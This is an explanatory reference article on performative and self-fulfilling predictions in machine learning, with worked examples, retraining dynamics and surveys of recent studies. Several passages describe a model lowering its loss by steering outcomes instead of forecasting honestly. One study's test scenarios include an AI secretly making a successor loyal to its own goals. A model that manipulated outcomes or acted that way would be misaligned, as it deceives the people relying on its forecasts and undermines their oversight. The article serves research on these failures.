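# Self-Fulfilling Predictions in Machine Learning: Effects of Training or Aims of the Model

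## How a prediction can change its own outcome

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the outcome or data distribution it is about. For example, suppose a newspaper prints an AI system's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank. Depositors read the estimate before deciding whether to withdraw their money, so a high estimate prompts withdrawals and a low one helps keep the bank safe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* to study what happens to the usual rules for judging forecasts when a forecast affects the event it predicts.

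The same thing happens wherever a model's output feeds into decisions about people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a lending model whose high default scores lead a bank to charge some applicants more interest. The extra interest makes the loan harder to repay, and some of those applicants default because of it. The paper also gives a medical example, in which a forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Predictions like these are called self-fulfilling because they help make themselves true.

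Other predictions are self-negating. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), drivers who see a forecast of light traffic on a road switch to it and fill it up. Sometimes people make a forecast in order to prevent what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) mentions American school districts that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating so that schools can step in and prove the low estimates wrong.

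### Do people respond to predictions about themselves?

In most of these cases, someone else, such as a bank, doctor or school, acts on the prediction. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people also change their own behavior because an AI has supposedly predicted it. They ran four studies with a total of 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

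Participants in the main task could take two boxes, A and B, or Box B alone. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The experimenters told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if it had predicted "Box B alone" and nothing if it had predicted "both". Participants did not learn the prediction before choosing, and they knew their choice could not change the contents. Taking both boxes therefore paid $1 more whatever Box B held, so someone who took only Box B was acting as though their choice was linked to the earlier prediction. In the control groups, the payoffs were the same, but a random wheel or generator determined what Box B held.

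In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the dollar when the AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 with the wheel. The gap was wider in the second study, which had 601 participants. There, 45.0% gave up the dollar when an AI system was only mentioned and 42.0% did so after a short chat with a chatbot, compared with 15.3% in both random groups. Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI framing multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

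They conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority on their own behaviour. That figure is a little high, since between 15% and 26% gave up the dollar when there was no predictor. The AI framing probably changed the choices of closer to 15% to 30% of participants. That is still a large effect, given that the AI was only a label. No AI in these experiments predicted anything. In the first study, for instance, the program always "predicted" Box B alone.

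The one-shot studies show only that the existence of a prediction influenced participants' choices. Its content could not have, because they chose without seeing it. The fourth study comes closer to a forecast that changes its own accuracy. In it, 201 people played five rounds and saw after each one what the AI had predicted, but the program made the same prediction for each participant in every round. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, and the gain came from the group for whom the program always predicted "both". Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of the gain may simply be a response to the payoffs, since Box B was always empty in that group and anyone who kept choosing it alone earned nothing. That is still a performative effect, because the prediction set the payoffs, which changed people's choices and made the same prediction more accurate.

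People can also act against a prediction about them. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) trained a classifier on roughly 15,700 past decisions in the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a passive recipient. They then showed some new participants a real prediction of how much they would give. Those participants gave somewhat less than people who saw no prediction, although the predictions did not significantly change how many people stayed within the predicted range. Participants who strongly disliked having their freedom restricted did tend to leave the range, by giving less. The effect of a prediction can therefore differ in size and even in direction between settings, so a general account cannot assume either.

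### Loss, influence maps and fixed points

The influence map f gives the probability of the outcome, f(p), once somebody has made prediction p. For tomorrow's rain, f is flat because the forecast does not affect the weather. For a bank run, f slopes upwards because predicting a higher probability of a run makes one more likely. For a forecast that prompts people to prevent the event, f slopes downwards.

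Loss measures how badly a prediction turned out, and training adjusts a model to reduce its loss. A common loss for a yes-or-no event is squared error (the Brier score), (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule. (Much of the literature uses scores, where higher is better; reversing the sign turns them into losses.) For an event with a fixed probability q, a rule is proper if reporting q gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. If the forecaster reports p, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope as p changes is 2(p − q), which is zero only where p equals q, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% minimizes their expected loss by reporting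 60%.

All of this depends on q being fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in 1956, requiring that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. If f(p) replaces q, the guarantee no longer holds, because changing the report also changes the probability it is meant to estimate.

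An accurate forecast under these conditions is usually defined as a fixed point, a prediction p for which f(p) = p, so it remains accurate after it has influenced the outcome. In the 1920s, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts inevitably make themselves inaccurate. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied in 1954 that a fixed point exists if f is continuous. Suppose f is plotted in a square, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. A continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

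More than one forecast can be accurate once published. The influence map that Oesterheld and colleagues give for the bank run has three such forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. A newspaper could print any of them and be right, but the results for the bank would be very different. Squared error does not help choose between 10% and 90%, since an accurate forecast of either has an expected loss of 0.09.

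If f jumps, it may have no fixed point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no single probability can be correct. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting many cases without distancing and few cases with it. Both predictions are correct whatever the policy makers do, because the forecast affects the cases only through the decision about distancing.

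When a prediction influences its outcome, the "best" prediction can mean two things. A prediction is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, with those data held fixed. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when its effect on the data is also counted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define both terms for models in general. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that follow from deploying model φ. Model θ is stable if no alternative θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ)), and optimal if no θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ′)). For a single probability under a strictly proper rule, a stable prediction is the same as a fixed point.

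Stability and optimality also differ in what a developer needs to check them. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can check stability with data from one deployed model by testing whether refitting to those data produces the same model. Checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every other model.

### A worked example

If the influence map is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the event has at least a 30% chance whatever the forecast, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real probability by half a point. Oesterheld and colleagues used a family of linear maps that includes this one in their simulations, but the calculations here are this reference's own.

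The fixed point solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. To find the expected loss for any report, put f(p) in place of q:

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

The squared terms cancel, so the expected loss is a straight line that falls as p rises. At the fixed point, where the forecast is honest and stable, the loss is 0.24. The loss is lowest, at 0.20, when the forecaster reports p = 1. That report raises the true probability to 0.8, so the forecast that minimizes the loss is wrong by 20 percentage points.

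To see where the advantage comes from, consider a small increase in p. It moves the loss in two ways. The report becomes a better or worse match for the current probability, which contributes the accuracy term, 2(p − f(p)). And the probability itself shifts, which contributes the influence term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the map, here 0.5. Added together:

2(p − 0.3 − 0.5p) + 0.5(1 − 2p) = (p − 0.6) + (0.5 − p) = −0.1

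| Report p | True probability f(p) | Expected loss | Accuracy term | Influence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

At 0.6 the forecast is accurate, so the accuracy term is zero, but the influence term is not. The loss for a report of 0.6 is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so making the event more likely lowers the expected loss. Raising the report above 0.6 makes the forecast less accurate but still lowers the expected loss. A training method that follows only the accuracy term settles at 0.6, while one that follows the sum of the two terms continues to 1.

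Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw the same distinction for larger changes, between what they call learning and steering. If the true probability stayed at 0.6, moving the prediction from 0.6 to 1 would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40, so the learning effect is an increase of 0.16. But the move also shifts the true probability to 0.8, which lowers the loss to 0.20, so the steering effect is a decrease of 0.20.

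The size of the distortion here depends heavily on the slope being exactly 0.5. If the fixed point stays at 0.6 but the slope is 0.2, the best report is about 0.63 and the true probability is then about 0.61. This lowers the loss by less than 0.001 compared with reporting the fixed point. The direction of the distortion depends on where the fixed point lies. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the fixed point is 0.4, and reporting 0 gives the lowest loss and pushes the true probability down to 0.2. In either direction, the influence term favours outcomes that are closer to certain, because they are easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the optimal report is almost never a fixed point.

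The example also shows that a self-fulfilling forecast is not by itself a sign that anything has exploited the loss. A report of 0.6 is self-fulfilling because it helps produce the probability it states, and it is honest because the event then happens 60% of the time. A report of 1 is false, since the event then fails to happen one time in five. It is also performative exploitation, which means lowering measured loss by changing the outcome instead of by predicting it better. An honest fixed point can still be harmful. The bank's depositors, for example, would much prefer the fixed point at 10% to the one at 90%.

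### Four routes from influence to behaviour

The arithmetic shows only that the loss is lower at 1. Whether a real system ends up there depends on how people trained, chose and used it. There are four main ways its influence could come to shape what it predicts.

- **Repeated retraining:** developers refit a model to outcomes that its earlier versions have changed, so influence enters through the data even when each update leaves the influence term out (in the worked example, this leads back to 0.6).
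- **Training that credits effects:** the training method measures loss after the outcome has responded and adjusts the model for the whole change, influence term included.
- **Selection among training runs:** each run may follow only the accuracy term, but developers or an automatic process keep the runs with the lowest loss, and some of those runs have a low loss because they shifted the outcome.
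- **A model that pursues its influence:** the model carries information about how its outputs change outcomes, and it chooses outputs for the sake of those changes.

These causes can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A system that reports 1 for events that happen 80% of the time might have got there by any of the last three routes, or it might simply be overconfident about events it does not affect. But each cause needs a different remedy. Where retraining is the cause, developers can record which outcomes earlier predictions affected, or collect some data that the model cannot influence. Where training credits a prediction for its effects, they can change the update so that it treats the outcome as fixed. That change may do nothing about selection, which happens outside the individual update. To address selection, developers have to change how they compare runs, for example by testing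 every candidate on outcomes that none of them could influence. If a finished model already works out its influence and uses it, its developers have to retrain it or control which questions it answers and who sees the answers.

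## Repeated retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Organisations that rely on a predictive model usually retrain it periodically on recent records. If the old version influenced the outcomes in those records, the new version learns from that influence, although nobody intended it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalised this process mathematically in *Performative Prediction*, a title Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later reused for their overview of the field.

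In repeated risk minimisation, developers deploy a model, collect the data that follow, find the model with the lowest loss on those data, then deploy that model and repeat the process. If θₜ is the model in use at round t, the next model is the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₜ)). Repeated gradient descent takes less computation, because developers only move the model one small step in the direction that reduces loss on the current data before redeploying it.

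In the main example, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, suppose the first forecast is 0.2. The event then happens 40% of the time, so a refit under squared error gives 0.4. That forecast raises the rate to 50%, the next refit gives 0.5, and the one after that gives 0.55. The forecasts approach 0.6, and the remaining distance halves each round. With gradient steps of size 0.25, the forecasts run 0.2, 0.3, 0.375, 0.43 and so on, and each round removes a quarter of the distance. (The arithmetic for this and the other small influence maps below is this reference's own.)

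On the way up from 0.2, the expected loss falls from 0.28 towards 0.24, which makes it look as if retraining seeks out a low loss. Starting from a forecast of 1 gives a different picture:

| Forecast in use | Event rate that follows | Loss in use | Refitted forecast | Its loss on the same records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.228 |
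| 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.235 | 0.625 | 0.234 |

Each refit lowers the loss on the developers' existing records, but once they deploy the refitted model, the event rate falls and the loss in use rises. Retraining moves the forecast away from the value with the lowest loss in use and back to the honest value of 0.6.

### Why the updates leave out the influence term

Treutlein and Hudson explain this behaviour in an analysis that later became an appendix to the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. They consider a model trained on one outcome at a time by stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method of training neural networks. The model forecasts p, the event happens with probability f(p), and the training code records y as 1 or 0. The code then computes the derivative of the loss (p − y)² with respect to p, treating y as a constant, and gets 2(p − y).

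Averaged over the two possible outcomes, that slope is 2(p − f(p)), which is the accuracy term. At a forecast of 0.6 in the main example, the slope is −0.8 when the event happens and +1.2 when it does not. If the event happens 60% of the time, these average to zero, and training does not tend to move the forecast. The influence term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), would appear only if the code differentiated the whole expected loss, including f. That term can't be calculated from the training record, which includes the outcome that followed a forecast of 0.6 but not what would have followed a forecast of 0.61.

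Programmers sometimes block part of a gradient with a stop-gradient, a function available in libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes doesn't need one, because each outcome enters the program as a fixed number.

Treutlein and Hudson also show why stable predictions and fixed points are the same under a strictly proper loss. With such a loss, the single best report is the true probability. Predicting p makes the true probability f(p), so p is the best report exactly when f(p) = p.

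All of this depends on how the code computes the update. If a method tries different forecasts and compares the resulting losses, it picks up the influence term even with the same loss function. The result also concerns what training reinforces, and Treutlein and Hudson caution that a trained model may still behave differently on new kinds of question.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ is the strong convexity of the loss, and β is its smoothness.

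Sensitivity, ε, is a limit on how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters move by one unit. The paper measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the main example, raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the event rate by 0.05, so ε is 0.5.

Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. The flatter the loss, the further a small change in the data can move its lowest point. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or the data change, so when β is high, a small shift in the data can change the refitted parameters a lot. For squared error on a single probability, both γ and β are 2.

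The condition in the main example is therefore 0.5 < 1. The theorem also implies that the distance to the stable point after a refit is at most εβ/γ times the distance before it. Here εβ/γ is 0.5, which matches the halving above.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is missing. To show what happens without strong convexity, Perdomo and colleagues use a parameter θ between −1 and 1 and a loss proportional to yθ, where the data respond so that y = εθ. The model is stable at zero. From any other start, the loss is a sloped straight line in θ, so the best refit lies at one end of the range. The model then jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond. They also construct an example in which retraining fails with a loss that is strongly convex but not smooth.

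Repeated retraining can fail to converge when the data are too sensitive to the model's forecasts. In a simple example, a forecast of p makes an event happen with probability f(p) = 1 − p, so the sensitivity ε is 1. A forecast of 0.2 makes the event happen 80% of the time, and refitting to 0.8 makes it happen 20% of the time, so the forecasts alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 without reaching the fixed point at 0.5. Small gradient steps converge to 0.5 because each step is too small to overshoot it. With a step size of 0.1, for example, the first three forecasts are 0.2, 0.32 and 0.39.

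Treutlein and Hudson's local result explains the difference. Full refitting converges to a fixed point from nearby if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. Gradient training with a small enough step size needs only a slope below 1, so a steep downward slope doesn't prevent convergence. If the slope is above 1, a forecast slightly above the fixed point raises the true probability by more than the forecast's error, and the next update pushes the forecast higher still. In the bank run example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a smooth curve that crosses the diagonal at all three without being tangent to it must have a slope above 1 at 60%. Retraining would therefore move the forecast away from 60% towards 10% or 90%, unless it started at exactly 60%.

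Perdomo and colleagues describe the stable model that retraining finds as having nearly minimal loss. They prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can differ between data points. In the main example L is 1, so the bound is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4, which is large for a probability. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the model's influence is weak.

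When predictions influence outcomes more strongly, retraining can still converge, but to a much worse result than the best report would give. With f(p) = 0.15 + 0.75p, the sensitivity is 0.75 and the fixed point is again 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.24. A report of 0 would have an expected loss of 0.15, and a report of 1 would have an expected loss of 0.10. The highest expected loss for any report under this map is about 0.25, so retraining settles close to the worst result available.

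### Decisions with a threshold

Many organisations act on a prediction only when it passes a cutoff. The outcome then jumps at the cutoff, so its sensitivity to the prediction has no limit. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example from earlier work by Bell and colleagues, in which an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it.

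Suppose the model correctly learns from old records that these patients face a 90% risk of death. The unit gives them extra care, and 20% die. Developers refit the model to the new records, and it now predicts 20%. The next patients get no extra care, 90% of them die, and another refit returns the forecast to 90%. If the groups are the same size, mortality averages 55%, although treating everyone would lower it to 20%. Gradient training does not converge either, because it raises the forecast until it crosses 70%, where extra care begins, and then lowers it again.

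The training method is not at fault, because no single probability is a fixed point here. Hudson notes that a forecast of exactly 70% would have the lowest loss. It is as close to 90% as the model can get without triggering the care that would make the forecast wrong, and it leaves every patient at the highest risk. Retraining keeps bringing the forecast back near the threshold, although it does not optimize for 70%.

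Developers might try to reduce the oscillation by refitting the model to all the records collected so far instead of only the latest. If the first forecast is 90%, the pooled death rate after each group is 20%, 55%, 67%, 73%, then 62%, and it eventually approaches 70%. In the long run, about two groups in seven receive the extra care. The forecast now looks steady and matches the overall death rate, but that rate is higher than it was under the oscillation. The forecast is also wrong for every group, because 20% die when the forecast is just above the threshold and 90% die when it is at or below the threshold.

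### Single stable models and mixtures

Two papers from 2026 deal with what developers can compute when a stable model exists, and what they can achieve if they don't limit themselves to a single model.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, study cases just beyond Perdomo and colleagues' condition, where εβ/γ is slightly above 1. Retraining can fail there, and they prove that the problem of finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists know no efficient method for such problems and doubt that one exists. The result holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. How far the ratio must exceed 1 depends on how precise an answer the developer wants. The paper also shows that, in the worst case,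 the number of refits any method needs grows exponentially.

These are worst cases over models with many parameters. For a single probability and a continuous f, a developer can easily find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The hardness result therefore rules out a general method that is guaranteed to find a fixed point, but a typical lender or hospital may still be able to find one.

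To get around this problem when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for large parameters, which increases γ until the condition holds. Anagnostides and colleagues object that a penalty strong enough to force convergence can remove the meaningful equilibria, so that retraining converges on a result the developers had no reason to want.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider a developer who keeps all the models from a series of training rounds and picks one at random for each forecast. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from using the mixture.

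The proof uses regret, which is the total loss of the models the developer used minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same records. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, averaged over the rounds, shrinks to zero whatever the records are. This guarantee holds even when an opponent sees each model before choosing the next record, so it also holds when a population reacts to each model. The mixture then falls short of stability by at most the average regret, in expectation. Refitting to all past data has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, and gradient descent with a suitable step size has no regret even if the loss is only convex.

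This result needs no assumption about how the data change in response to the model. It therefore covers jumps like the one in the hospital example and one that Farina and Perdomo cite from Wisconsin, where schools assign help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. It also covers standard losses that the older theorem excludes, such as squared error for a linear model, which is not strongly convex at each data point. But the guarantee for gradient descent assumes that developers redeploy the model after every update. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether it holds when developers make many updates between releases.

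They see their result as an explanation of why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. That is reasonable, but stability removes the developers' reason to retrain without making the outcomes any better. The hospital that refits to all its past records has such a stable mixture. Its forecasts cluster around 70%, no single replacement would do better on the records they produce, and 70% of the patients die.

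### Two fixed points and no choice between them

Retraining can also settle and still leave people much worse off than they need to be. Suppose f(p) = 0.1 for any forecast below 0.5, and f(p) = 0.7 otherwise. A lender might produce this pattern by charging ordinary interest to borrowers with a predicted default risk below 50% and very high interest to everyone else.

If the first forecast is 0.3, borrowers pay ordinary interest, 10% of them default, and retraining changes the forecast to 0.1, where it stays. If the first forecast is 0.55, the same borrowers pay the higher rate, 70% default, and the forecast becomes 0.7 and stays there. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7 are both accurate once the lender has acted on them. Retraining reaches one or the other after a single round, even though the jump in f violates the condition in the convergence theorem, because that condition is sufficient for convergence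 but not necessary.

The expected loss at an accurate forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.21 at 0.7. A procedure that minimized loss while accounting for the forecast's effect on defaults would choose 0.1 from any starting point. Retraining that starts at 0.55 settles at 0.7, with more than twice the loss, because each refit treats the current default rate as fixed, and 0.7 gives the lowest loss on those records.

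Nothing in this process steered the model towards the high fixed point, and the loss is lower at the low one. An outsider who saw the lender's forecasts come true might still suspect that the model had learned to cause defaults. The forecast of 0.55 could have come from a small or unrepresentative sample, and retraining then made the mistaken estimate accurate through its effect on the interest rate. If the fixed points were at 0.5 and 0.9 instead, the more harmful one would have the lower loss, but the starting point would still determine where retraining ended up. Experiments can test for this dependence on the starting point.

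Data that the forecast did not influence can remove the bad fixed point, but only if there is enough of it. Suppose the lender charges ordinary interest to a randomly chosen share s of these borrowers, whatever the forecast, and refits one forecast to everyone. If the others pay the higher rate, the overall default rate is 0.7 − 0.6s. If a tenth of borrowers are exempt, the default rate is 0.64, so the forecast stays above 0.5 and the others keep paying the higher rate. Once the exempt share passes one third, the default rate drops below 0.5 and retraining brings the forecast to 0.1 from any starting point. A lender who compares the default rates of the two groups needs far fewer exemptions, because a modest sample is enough to detect the gap between 10% and 70%.

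### Generative models and the material they influence

A generative model can enter the same loop when developers train it on its own earlier output, or on human choices that its output has shaped. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop with both features. In each round, a model produces candidates, users choose the ones they prefer, and developers train the next model on those choices. The users' preferences also drift towards whatever the model now produces.

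Each update fits the model to the chosen items as fixed data, so it leaves out the influence term, just as retraining a forecaster does. Even so, Wei and colleagues prove that, without outside data, the system is at equilibrium when the model produces only one item and users prefer that item's features. Every item has such an equilibrium, and an item with distinct features takes over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both output and preferences. A model that has collapsed onto one item predicts its own training data perfectly and so reaches the lowest possible loss, although no update rewarded it for making the data trivial to predict.

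In their main experiment, the researchers used an image generator and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, simulated users selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on the selection. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplane images rose from about 10% to more than 95%. The model moved towards cats instead when the users initially preferred cats.

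The experiment simulates people with a formula, so it cannot show that real preferences drift in this way. The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the original taste still carried about 82% of the weight after 20 rounds. Repeated selection by this nearly fixed taste, rather than drift, would account for most of the collapse. Wei and colleagues report that changing the drift rate left the overall pattern the same.

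Adding outside data kept the output close to even from both starting preferences. In this test, 90% of each training set consisted of real images spread evenly over the classes. Wei and colleagues connect the result to their theorem that enough outside data leaves only one equilibrium, as it does for the lender. However, the theorem does not guarantee the stability they found when the model's own output made up the other 10%. At the selection strength they used, its condition allows that output to make up only about one part in ten billion of the training data, by this reference's calculation. They describe the limit as conservative.

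The choice of outside data mattered as well as the amount. The researchers wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When evenly spread outside data made up half the training data, all four classes were below 8% after 20 rounds. All four stayed above 8% with outside data designed to meet that target, although it made up only a third of the training data.

Language models may also learn from what people write about AI. If a model trained on descriptions of AI systems as deceptive or power-seeking became more like that as a result, the descriptions would have helped to make themselves true. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text changes a model's behaviour. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI.

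The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well. They tested each model with questions that described a short scenario and offered two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. They had generated the synthetic documents to match one set of questions, drawn from articles, and held back a second set, drawn from textbooks.

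| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-back textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that text about aligned AI improves a model's behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that text about misaligned AI worsens it. Adding text about aligned AI greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers on both sets of questions. Adding text about misaligned AI raised the rate by six points on the questions it matched and did not raise it on the others. Filtering also lowered the rate on both sets, but the blocklist removed general discussion of AI along with the negative portrayals, so the drop can't be attributed to removing the negative portrayals alone.

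The differences partly persisted after the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with added text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with added text about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple self-fulfilling effect. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

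Their study tests only the effect of text on models, which is half of the loop. The researchers used existing text or instructed other language models to write it, and the trained models' behaviour did not change what anyone wrote about AI. Whether the full loop would reinforce itself also depends on how strongly a model's behaviour changes public writing and how much of that writing reaches the next training set. For small changes, the effect of one full round is roughly the product of the effects of its two halves, so even a strong effect of text on models could fade if writers hardly responded to how the models behaved.

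## Training that rewards a prediction for its effects

Ordinary retraining leaves out the influence term. Other training methods try different predictions and reinforce those followed by low losses, so they reward a prediction for its effect on the outcome as well as for its accuracy. A single training run with such a method can teach a model to lower its loss by influencing the outcome.

### Trying reports and comparing losses

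The best-known method of this kind is the policy gradient. The model's policy is a set of probabilities for the reports it might make, and training shifts those probabilities towards reports that received above-average reward.

Take the main example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and suppose the policy reports 0.55 or 0.65 with equal probability, so that it averages 0.6, the honest fixed point. After a report of 0.55, the event happens 57.5% of the time and the expected loss is 0.245. After a report of 0.65, it happens 62.5% of the time and the expected loss is 0.235. Training therefore moves the policy upwards. If the event happened 60% of the time whatever the report, both reports would have an expected loss of 0.2425 and the policy would stay where it was. (The calculations with small influence maps are again this reference's own.)

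The policy follows the full slope, which is −0.1 at every report, so its report rises until it reaches 1. Ordinary training uses the same squared error and the same kind of outcomes, but it differentiates the loss on each sampled outcome and settles at 0.6.

The pull towards 1 is weak compared with the random variation in the loss. After a report of 0.65, the loss is about 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it does not. The model would have to make each of the two reports about 940 times before the expected difference between their average losses was twice its standard error. A short training run could easily miss an influence this small.

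A policy gradient reflects a report's influence on the outcome only if the outcome depends on the report the model sampled. If developers train on old bank records, no report can change the outcomes, so the method favours accurate reports. Treutlein and Hudson also point to decoupled approval, which samples the action a system takes separately from the action it receives feedback on. For a forecaster, this could mean publishing one sampled report and scoring another against the outcome. The scored report would have no effect on that outcome, so in the main example training would settle at 0.6.

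When the prediction influences the outcome more strongly, the result can depend on where training starts. If f(p) = 0.15 + 0.75p, the expected loss is highest at a report of 0.45 and falls in both directions. A policy gradient that starts below 0.45 moves to 0, where the event happens 15% of the time, and one that starts above it moves to 1, where the event happens 90% of the time. Retraining with the same f settles at 0.6 from any start. Dependence on the starting point is therefore not enough to identify retraining as the cause.

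In value learning, a more direct approach, the system estimates the average loss that follows each report and chooses the report with the lowest estimate. In the main example, the estimates approach 0.3 − 0.1p, so the system chooses 1. It also chooses 1 with the steeper map, wherever it starts, as long as it has tried the whole range of reports. Treutlein and Hudson argue mathematically that both policy gradients and value learning lead to performatively optimal reports, but did not train models to check. Real systems can be less predictable, and Krueger and colleagues have reported failures of Q-learning, a common form of value learning.

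### Estimating the influence term on purpose

Some researchers want a model to take its influence on the data into account. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which uses past deployments to estimate a gradient term for this influence and adds it to the ordinary gradient.

Developers deploy a few models trained with ordinary gradient updates and record the data that follow each one. They then compare changes in the data with changes in the model. In the main example, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.3 lead to event rates of 40% and 45%, so the estimated slope of the influence map is 0.5. At a forecast of 0.3, the accuracy term is −0.3 and the influence term is +0.2, for a total of −0.1. With a step size of 0.25, the forecast rises by 0.025 each round, passes 0.6 without slowing and reaches 1 after 28 rounds.

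Izzo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. In one test, the model set prices for five goods, and demand for each good fell as its price rose. Ordinary gradient descent treated current demand as fixed and settled on prices that brought in less than the maximum revenue. Performative gradient descent followed the same path at first, then turned back towards the best prices. It also cut the loss by about 9% in a spam-filter simulation and by more than a factor of ten in a regression problem. To use the method, developers need to know the general form of the data, such as a bell curve whose mean moves. The proof that it converges also assumes that the loss, including the effect of the model's influence on the data, is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards.

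*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives conditions under which that assumption holds. If the data vary with the model in a certain way, which linear influence maps satisfy, the loss is convex when the sensitivity ε is at most γ/(2β). This is half the limit below which retraining is guaranteed to converge. For squared error on a single probability, the threshold is 0.5. The main example has exactly this sensitivity, so its loss is a straight line. At a slope of 0.75 the loss curves downwards, so a policy gradient can end up at either 0 or 1.

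They also propose a two-stage method. First, developers deploy randomly varied models and use the results to estimate the influence map. Then they calculate which model would have the lowest loss once its influence is counted. In the main example, a straight line fitted to the event rates after random forecasts would recover 0.3 + 0.5p, and the calculation would give a forecast of 1. In a simulation of credit scoring, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while a generic trial-and-error method had not fully converged after a million. If developers know how a forecast leads to a decision, they can also pass the gradient through that decision, as Hudson did in some experiments.

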